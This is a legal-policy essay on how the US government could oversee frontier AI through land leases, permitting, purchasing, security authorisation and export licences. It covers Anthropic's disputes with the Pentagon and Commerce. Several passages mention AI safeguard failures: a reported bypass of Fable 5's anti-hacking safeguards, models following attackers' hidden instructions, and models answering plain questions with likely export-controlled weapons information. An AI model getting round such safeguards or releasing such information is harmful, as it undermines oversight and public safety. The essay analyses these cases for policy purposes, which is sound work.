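Many data centres on private land get less scrutiny than this. In 2023 the Supreme Court greatly reduced the number of streams and wetlands that the Clean Water Act protects. In *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, Willson (2026) reports that POLITICO analysed 95 Army Corps documents and permit records and found at least 26 data centres going ahead with streamlined water permits and dozens more with none. Near Canton, Ohio, the Corps gave the public no chance to comment before issuing the only federal permit that an Amazon-backed project needed. In Milam County, Texas, the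 developers of a site of more than 600 acres for OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank withdrew their permit request after concluding that federal law no longer covered its wetlands.

### Executive Order 14318

President Trump wants these reviews to be faster and rarer. Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, which appears in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. It also covers the things they depend on, including power plants, transmission lines and chips. Any of these is a "Qualifying Project" if it meets one of four tests:

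- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load;
- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defence, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The order covers only data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, so practically every data centre it covers will qualify. OpenAI's planned buildings in Ohio average 472 megawatts each. None of the tests concerns the models a developer will train or how it will keep them safe.

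For qualifying projects, agencies must look for categorical exclusions they already have, and the Council on Environmental Quality must work with them on new ones. These exclusions may save time on routine work such as laying cable. The statute requires that an excluded category of action "normally" have no significant effect on the environment, and an agency would struggle to show this for leasing land for a multi-gigawatt campus with its own gas plants.

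The order also tries to remove most federal funding from NEPA's reach. If federal assistance is less than half of a project's total cost, agencies are to presume that it does not amount to "substantial Federal control and responsibility". The government could therefore contribute $49 billion to a $100 billion campus, and agencies would still start by presuming that NEPA did not require a review.

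This is hard to reconcile with the statute, because the U.S. Code's exclusion for financial help depends on how much control the agency has. Applying that test means reading the loan or grant agreement to see what the agency can do under it. An agency that pays 10 per cent of the cost may hold a veto over the design, while one that pays 60 per cent may have no say. Under the definition, the amount of money matters only for the exclusion of projects with "no or minimal" federal funding, and 49 per cent is plainly not minimal.

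NEPA's general definition of a major federal action sets no percentage threshold for federal funding. Congress did set one in 2024, when it exempted certain subsidised chip factories from NEPA, including those whose federal grants cover no more than 10 per cent of the cost.

The order can't change the statute, and its terms require agencies to apply it consistently with the law. The presumption is defensible as a starting point if officials then check what powers their agreement gives them. After *Seven County*, a judge might well accept the result. An agency that relied on the percentage alone would have a much weaker case.

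The more control an agency has over a project, the easier it becomes to rebut the presumption, so an agency that wants to avoid an environmental review has a reason to impose few conditions. That incentive is awkward for anyone who wants model testing. A duty to hand over test results probably wouldn't be enough to rebut the presumption, but a right to halt operations could be.

The presumption applies only to financial help, so it does not affect leases of federal land or wetlands permits.

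### Loans, grants and shares

The same order directs the Commerce Department to set up financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. Tax incentives are a weak basis for triggering review because officials usually cannot refuse them to a company that meets the conditions in tax law. Offtake agreements, in which the government promises to buy what a project produces, fall under government purchasing.

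With a loan or grant, officials choose the recipient and negotiate terms within limits set by the statute that provides the money. But the recipients are mostly power companies and chipmakers. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, the one at issue in *Metropolitan Edison*. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power. The loan covers well over half of the restart's estimated $1.6 billion cost, so the presumption would not apply to it. But a loan condition about frontier models would have bound Constellation, which does not train any.

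The government could also take shares in a developer, and its rights as an owner would continue after the company had spent the money. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using awards it had promised the company but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A stake on those terms in a frontier developer would give the government little information about the developer's models, so it would have to negotiate specific rights, such as access to safety tests or advance notice of a release.

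Frontier developers have so far raised their money mainly from private investors and partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. If private funding became scarce, a developer might seek public money, which would make federal funding a much stronger basis for review.

### Lease terms that would reach the models

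The government has already drafted lease terms that go beyond the building. President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), planned to lease Energy and Defense Department land for frontier data centres. Bidders were to describe the training they proposed to do and how they would secure the site. So far as the law allowed, the leases were then to require:

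- security standards for model weights developed, used or stored there;
- an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, to help evaluate the risks of models trained or run there;
- reports on who had financed the site and the models;
- cooperation with regular assessments of what models developed there meant for national security.

President Trump revoked the order six months later in Executive Order 14318, which puts nothing like these terms in their place.

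Biden's terms show that a land lease can include conditions unrelated to land, but they would have needed tightening. The evaluation agreement was meant to "facilitate collaborative research". It set no deadline for testing and specified no result that would stop a developer from going ahead. It also bound whoever owned or operated the data centre, which may not be the company training the model. In Ohio, for example, SB Energy will own and operate the buildings and OpenAI will rent them.

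A lease meant to cover OpenAI's models would therefore have to require SB Energy to write the testing duties into its contract with OpenAI and let the department enforce them directly. It would also have to specify which models it covers. A developer can split training between sites and finish a model elsewhere, so the terms should cover any frontier model that gets more than a set share of its training at the site.

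The lease should also set deadlines. It could require the developer to show, before training starts, how it will protect the weights, and to give CAISI the finished model some weeks before releasing it or using it widely internally. OpenAI's lease runs for 20 years, during which it will train many generations of models, so the terms should require whatever tests CAISI uses at the time rather than a list fixed at signing.

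Enforcement is harder because the tenant of a $100 billion campus knows that no energy secretary is likely to evict it over a late test report. Smaller penalties, such as a daily charge or a temporary bar on new training runs, are more credible. A phased lease, like the one under negotiation at Savannah River, also lets the department withhold the next piece of land until the developer has met its obligations on the last. A duty to test would be easier to defend in court than a ban on releasing a model, because a ban could violate constitutional limits on conditions that restrict speech.

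### Building somewhere else

A developer with enough private capital can avoid all these terms by building elsewhere, which is their main weakness. The Texas project went ahead without even a wetlands permit, and most of the Ohio buildings are planned for private land. If testing caused long delays, developers would have another reason to stay off federal property.

The usual reply is that good sites are scarce. Large data centres need a lot of power in one place, and many towns don't want them. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, says officials are using federal land partly to "overcome growing local opposition". The Department of Energy advertises the existing transmission lines, water supply and fibre connections at its Paducah site. A developer in a hurry might accept a few weeks of testing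 to get a site like that a year or two sooner.

The Ohio project only partly supports this reply. Its first 800 megawatts will run mainly on the existing grid, which is an advantage, but after that SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on more than 9 gigawatts of new gas generation. The company seems to value being near the old enrichment plant more than being on its site.

Even so, the Energy Department got more than rent from the deal. Its fact sheet lists the lease alongside SB Energy's commitments to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and to offer spare power to the public grid. Those commitments cover the whole project, including the parts on private land. The department could have sought model testing across the campus in the same negotiation, and it would have had the most leverage before it agreed to the lease. It may still have that chance at Savannah River, where Amentum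 was negotiating in July 2026.

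## Government purchasing of AI

A developer that builds on private land with private money may still want the federal government as a customer. An agency's decision to buy AI is discretionary, and the agency can set terms for the purchase. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists conditions on federal funding among the more promising ways to oversee frontier models without a new statute. The main weaknesses of relying on purchases are that a sale normally comes after training and that the developer can refuse to sell.

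### From tender to contract

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants a model to help its staff read medical records and decide benefit claims. When it invites bids, it can require bidders to submit test results, such as how often the model invents a diagnosis or how easily an attacker can make it leak records. Procurement law allows restrictive conditions only as far as the agency's needs or another law justify them, so the tests should relate to the work. The department could easily justify a test for leaks, but it would struggle to justify a test of whether the model can help design a pathogen.

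The contract can then impose duties that last as long as the service. The vendor might have to warn the agency before replacing the model, let it test the new version, and report security incidents. If the vendor breaks these terms, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract. Many agencies buy models through a cloud company or reseller, so the contract must also require that company to pass the duties on to the developer.

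The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already tests models before using them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these tests for Claude, Anthropic's model. The department and outside cloud providers give each new version prompts that mimic real tasks, then compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. It cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the department can test before using.

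This testing comes close to a recurring federal review of a private frontier model, but a bad result would only keep the model off the department's systems, and Anthropic could still sell it to everyone else. The tested version may also differ from the one the public uses. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, the monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Testing Claude Gov would therefore reveal little about how well the commercial safeguards work.

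### Security authorisation for cloud services

A cloud service needs a security check before a federal agency puts data in it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies share the results so that each does not repeat the whole check. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs the programme, which Congress wrote into law in 2022.

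In the traditional process, the provider documents its security controls and an accredited outside assessor tests them. An agency then authorises the service, and other agencies can reuse the evidence. Services are rated low, moderate or high by how much harm a breach could do. The provider must keep monitoring the service and reporting problems. GSA began moving to a faster, more automated process in 2025.

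In June 2025, GSA and the Defense Department authorised Claude at FedRAMP's high level and at the department's impact levels 4 and 5. Together these are the highest cloud-security certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information.

A FedRAMP assessor reviews security controls, such as who can log in, how the provider encrypts data and how it responds to a break-in. These controls help protect any model weights held inside the authorised service, but they don't ordinarily cover the separate computers where a developer trains its models, which hold other copies of the weights. The assessor also doesn't check whether the model can write malicious software.

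GSA could probably add stronger protection for model weights, because their theft is plainly a matter of cloud security. It would have a harder time using the programme to assess what the public might do with a model that works as its developer intended.

### The White House's purchasing rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on federal AI in April 2025. The memorandum on using AI, M-25-21, applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" uses, where a system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before such a use begins, the agency must test the system and write an AI impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data and likely effects, and the findings of an independent reviewer within the agency.

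The federal government already requires something close to the algorithmic impact statements that Selbst and Reisman proposed for public bodies. But each assessment covers only one agency's use of a model. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs could assess how a model handles benefit claims without examining what else the model can do. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and national-security systems are exempt.

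The companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to write contracts that support this testing and monitoring. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercially available models without its explicit consent. Contracts should also require vendors to tell the agency before adding new AI features to a service.

OMB added a third memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against what he called "woke AI". It requires the large language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, technical summaries known as model, system or data cards, user guidance and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including evaluation results. The president's order told OMB to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose model weights.

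These memoranda show that the White House can, without asking Congress, demand documents from every company that sells language models to the government. None of them requires a developer to test whether its model can help someone break into a network or make a weapon. A president who wanted CAISI's test results could try adding them to the required documents, and the next president could remove that requirement.

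GSA drafted a standard AI clause for its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts in March 2026. The draft required vendors to disclose any AI systems they used on a contract and to report security incidents within 72 hours. It also gave the government a licence to use the AI for any lawful purpose and barred refusals based on the vendor's own policies. Purchasing terms can evidently remove a developer's safeguards as well as add tests.

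### How far a purchasing condition can go

An agency can justify a condition in its own tender by its need for a particular product. To put the same condition in every federal contract, a president usually relies on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets the president set policies for an economical and efficient purchasing system.

Courts have disagreed about how far the president can use federal purchasing to impose conditions on contractors. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld President Carter's order that large contractors follow his limits on wages and prices. The court required a "close nexus" between the condition and economical, efficient purchasing, and found one because lower prices would directly save the government money. In 2003 the same court was more lenient, upholding an order that contractors post notices about workers' rights concerning union membership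 and fees, although it conceded that the link to efficiency might seem attenuated.

A purchasing condition that conflicts with another federal statute can fail even if it would save money. President Clinton barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down the order because federal labour law allows employers to hire permanent replacements.

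The most recent big test was President Biden's 2021 order that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19. Biden argued that a healthier workforce would lose fewer days to illness. Appeals courts in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits rejected this as a basis for the mandate. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act concerns the efficiency of the government's purchasing system, not the efficiency of contractors. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and upheld the mandate, but vacated its ruling after Biden withdrew the requirement.

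A contract clause about the model an agency is buying should be upheld under any of these rulings. A model that leaks records or follows an attacker's hidden instructions is a bad purchase, and testing for those faults is ordinary quality control. A clause covering every model the vendor makes looks more like the vaccine mandate for federal contractors, because it uses the contract to govern conduct outside the contracted work.

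A company-wide rule on protecting weights falls between the two. A thief who broke into a developer's commercial systems might also reach the version it sells to the government, so the agency could argue that it needs the whole company to be secure. It could not make a similar argument for testing an unrelated model that it will never use.

The First Amendment is another reason for a narrow clause. Under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even when it could have withheld the benefit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), Congress had offered money for fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, but only to groups with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition by six votes to two, holding that the government could decide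 what its programme paid for but not use the money to control what recipients said outside it.

Asking for test results on a model the agency is buying concerns the product itself, but requiring the developer to endorse the president's views on AI, or to train all its commercial models to give approved answers, would reach well beyond the purchase. Courts have not settled how far a model's answers count as its developer's speech, so a condition on the content of those answers carries more legal risk than a condition on security.

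The Supreme Court held in 1996 that government contractors, like government employees, have some protection against losing public work because of what they say. That protection became central to the largest dispute so far over the government's terms for buying AI.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the department's prompts.

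In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed to drop most restrictions but kept these two. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do for surveillance. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

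The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei at a meeting on 24 February 2026 that Anthropic had until 27 February to accept. If it did not, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would bar a military supplier from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

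Hegseth formally made two designations in early March, under different statutes. One statute was section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed in response to fears that foreign powers would tamper with defence technology. Just Security, a site on national-security law, describes it as a tailored power to override normal contracting for the most sensitive military systems. Section 3252 gives the secretary no authority over other agencies' purchases or contractors' unrelated business. The other statute was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly.

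Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under the 2018 Act, and it filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation under the 2018 Act. The judges weighed the financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). For the time being, contractors could not use Claude in Defense Department work but could use it on other agencies' projects, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

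### The ruling of 27 August

Judge Lin decided almost all of the San Francisco case in Anthropic's favour without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts.

On free speech, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public stance on military AI. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's politics and rhetoric when they announced the sanctions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a memo justifying the designation that cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason. The government argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and had been punished only after rejecting the contract term. Lin was unconvinced because the department had worked under the usage limits for two years, and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

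Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that the usual balancing test for such cases did not apply because the boycott went far beyond the government's own contracts. Lin also held that Anthropic would have won even under that test. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, also regards the sanctions as retaliation and suspects that a later export order against Anthropic may have been retaliatory too.

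Lin held that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government blacklisted it, because the government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. A hearing might have changed the result. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the company produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. By the summer the government had narrowed its concern to the possibility that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

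Under the Administrative Procedure Act, Lin found several separate faults:

- **The boycott had no legal basis.** The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid all dealings with Anthropic.
- **Anthropic did not fit the definition.** Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly.
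- **Hegseth skipped required steps.** He asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but never explained to Congress which ones he had considered. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, and Michael wrote it instead.
- **The stated reasons looked like a pretext.** Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. On 4 March, two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

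Lin also ruled that the Defense Department and eight other agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority when they cut off Anthropic. Lin did not extend that finding to five more agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because Anthropic had not shown that they had reached a final decision. The Everglades challengers also lost because there was no final decision. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers because it cited too little to show that he clearly lacked the power to give the instruction.

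Under the ruling, the Defense Department may choose another supplier, and agencies may lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic. An agency can therefore probably still buy only from developers that agree to "any lawful use". By the same reasoning, it could buy only from developers that accept safety tests. It would run into legal trouble if it punished a developer for publicly criticising the tests, or tried to cut the developer off from customers whose business had nothing to do with the government.

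In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses of a critical system. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury and the federal housing regulator also had to stop using Claude.

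### The D.C. Circuit disagrees

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 Act. The disagreement arises partly because the statutes differ.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at issue | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also includes "manipulating" a product |
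| Bad motive needed? | Yes, according to Judge Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
| Result | Set aside in August 2026 | Upheld in September 2026 |

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old version forever. He concluded that this made Anthropic a risk under the 2018 Act, however noble its intentions. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

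The majority also saw the department's motive differently. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless, because Anthropic had since raised its objections with the department, which rejected them.

Judge Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and subversive, like the other verbs in the statute, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

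Katsas has a point about training, since a developer's choices can affect what a future model refuses to do, whatever the contract says. But every developer makes such choices, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier for national security than any other "black box" model. The government's concern is a good reason to test every supplier's new versions, though a poor reason to exclude a single supplier.

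The majority's reading could make the 2018 Act a powerful basis for review. If a developer's control over training is a supply-chain risk, a defence secretary could tolerate the risk in return for safety tests or access to training records. The secretary could equally threaten developers into abandoning safeguards, which is closer to what happened to Anthropic. The technology trade group CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a risk.

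Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as continuing that month. In the San Francisco case, the government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

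Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems, including systems that contractors supply.

### What a federal contract is worth to a developer

Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year. In February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum, the company put its annualised revenue at $14 billion. Refusing the department's terms therefore put less than 1 per cent of its revenue at risk, an amount a developer can afford to lose over a condition it dislikes.

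In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic estimated that the wider sanctions could eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

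An agency could lawfully use its contracts to promote safety review by requiring any frontier model that contractors use in their federal work to go through CAISI's tests first. An aircraft maker that used Claude to write flight software for the Air Force would need a tested version, but its marketing department could use any model. The condition would affect far more of a developer's revenue than direct federal sales do, and it would still concern the quality of something the government was buying. It would also be expensive to enforce, since contractors would have to track which models their staff and suppliers used.

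Even then, an agency would have to be willing to go without a model whose developer refused the tests. The government did not go without Anthropic's models for long. In April 2026, less than two months after the president's ban and with Lin's injunction in force, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model. News reports at about the same time said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

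## Export licences for AI models

A developer that refuses to sell to the federal government can still sell abroad, and it probably employs researchers from many countries. Export law gives the Commerce Department power over both. The department can refuse a licence or attach conditions, and a company that exports without one risks criminal penalties. In June 2026 Commerce used this power against Anthropic, and two frontier models went offline worldwide for 18 days. Commerce's legal authority to do this is doubtful.

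### What needs a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), lets the government control the export of "items" that have both civilian and military uses. An item is a commodity, software or technology. Technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use another item, so a design can count as an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

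Four kinds of transaction can need a licence. The examples assume that a model's weights are an item.

| Transaction | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States in any manner | Copying weights to a server in Ireland |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | Giving the weights to a French researcher in San Francisco |
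| Reexport | Sending an item from one foreign country to another, or releasing technology to a foreign person abroad | Moving the weights from Ireland to Singapore |
| In-country transfer | Changing an item's user or use within one foreign country | One Irish company passing the weights to another |

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments and companies not organised to do business in the United States.

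Technology is "released" when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it or when somebody explains it to them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a deemed export can involve source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run.

Most exports need no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* applies the export regulations to almost everything in the United States or of American origin, but a company needs a licence only if another rule requires one for that item, destination or user. The Commerce Department can impose that requirement in two main ways.

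The Commerce Department can add an item to the Commerce Control List by rule, usually with technical thresholds that apply to every company. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets out a special procedure for emerging technologies. Several agencies must together identify the technologies that are essential to national security, taking account of foreign progress, the effect of controls on American research, and whether controls would work. The procedure must include a public comment period.

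Commerce can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The letter takes effect at once, and Commerce does not publish it. It has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

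### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce published the AI diffusion rule, which put the weights of some AI models on the control list for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, except those whose developers had published the weights. The rule also limited how many advanced chips companies could send to most countries.

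The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the entry for model weights as rescinded, while Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes it as still listed but unenforced. Either way, developers did not have to apply for licences under it in June 2026. The entry would not have covered hosted access, because it concerned the weights themselves.

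### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against its use for hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

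Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their findings reached the government. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic considered the finding minor. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models from several developers could find the same software flaws.

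At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before sending either model abroad or providing it to a foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

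Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the letter did not forbid serving Americans. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and serving one Canadian on a work visa in Chicago could have put it in breach.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Export law doesn't ordinarily require a licence to serve an American company at home, so the permission mattered legally because of these organisations' foreign employees.

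Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops harmless coding work more often than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to expand the government's early access to future models and their safeguards, provide staff to help test them, and warn it promptly of serious bypasses. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models could be diverted. He did not say which of Anthropic's changes had reduced that risk.

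Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

### The provisions in the letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

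One possible legal basis is the part of the Act on emerging technologies. It allows interim controls, including by telling a company that it needs a licence, but only for technology "identified pursuant to" the interagency procedure. The government's best argument that AI meets this condition is that Commerce invited public comment in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. However, asking for comments on a broad category is some way short of identifying a technology as essential to national security.

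Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked about this procedure in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The following month Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not approve "is informed" letters, according to S&P Global (2026).

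Kessler has a point about letters in general. The Act requires other agencies to take part in decisions on licence applications, and a separate provision lets Commerce notify companies individually that they need a licence. But the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited has its own interagency procedure, which comes before any control. If that procedure had not already identified models like these, Commerce skipped a step that the Act requires.

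The other provision, § 744.22(b), is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers that risk plausible, given the models' reported abilities, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to bar every foreign person. The government could reply that a ban limited to a few countries would not work, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere under a false name. That is a real problem, but the same argument would support a worldwide ban on almost any powerful software sold online.

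Whichever provision Commerce relies on, it also needs an item and an export. Whether both exist depends on whether Commerce is controlling the model's weights, its answers or people's use of a hosted model.

### Weights

Model weights are the part of an AI system that export law fits best, because copying them to a foreign server sends something abroad, and whoever receives them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights "the actual technology item itself" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare.

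One way to challenge a control on weights is to argue that they fall outside the definition of technology, which covers only information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. Mayer Brown observes that the June letter named no such item. The government could answer that weights are necessary for using the model's software, which does nothing useful without them.

A lawyer could argue that weights are software in machine-readable form, like object code. If so, giving them to a foreign researcher inside the United States would not be a deemed export, though sending them abroad would still be an export. The 2025 rule avoided this argument by classifying weights as technology, and a court would probably accept that classification if Commerce adopted it again.

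An export control on model weights would have done little to restrict Fable 5's customers, because they never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

### Outputs

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export controls apply to a model's answers as they do to a person's, because the law defines controlled technology by its content, not by who or what produced it. For example, an American consultant might need a licence to email an engineer in Shanghai usable instructions for correcting a fault in a controlled radar component. By the article's reasoning, the same instructions from a hosted American model might need one too. The article treats the company that runs the model and gives people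 access to it as the exporter.

The Law Reform Institute tested whether models from four leading American developers would produce information controlled under the separate rules for weapons. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to defeat the safeguards. Every model produced information that an expert judged likely to be controlled in at least one category. Nobody checked the answers by building anything from them, so the tests do not show how useful the information would have been.

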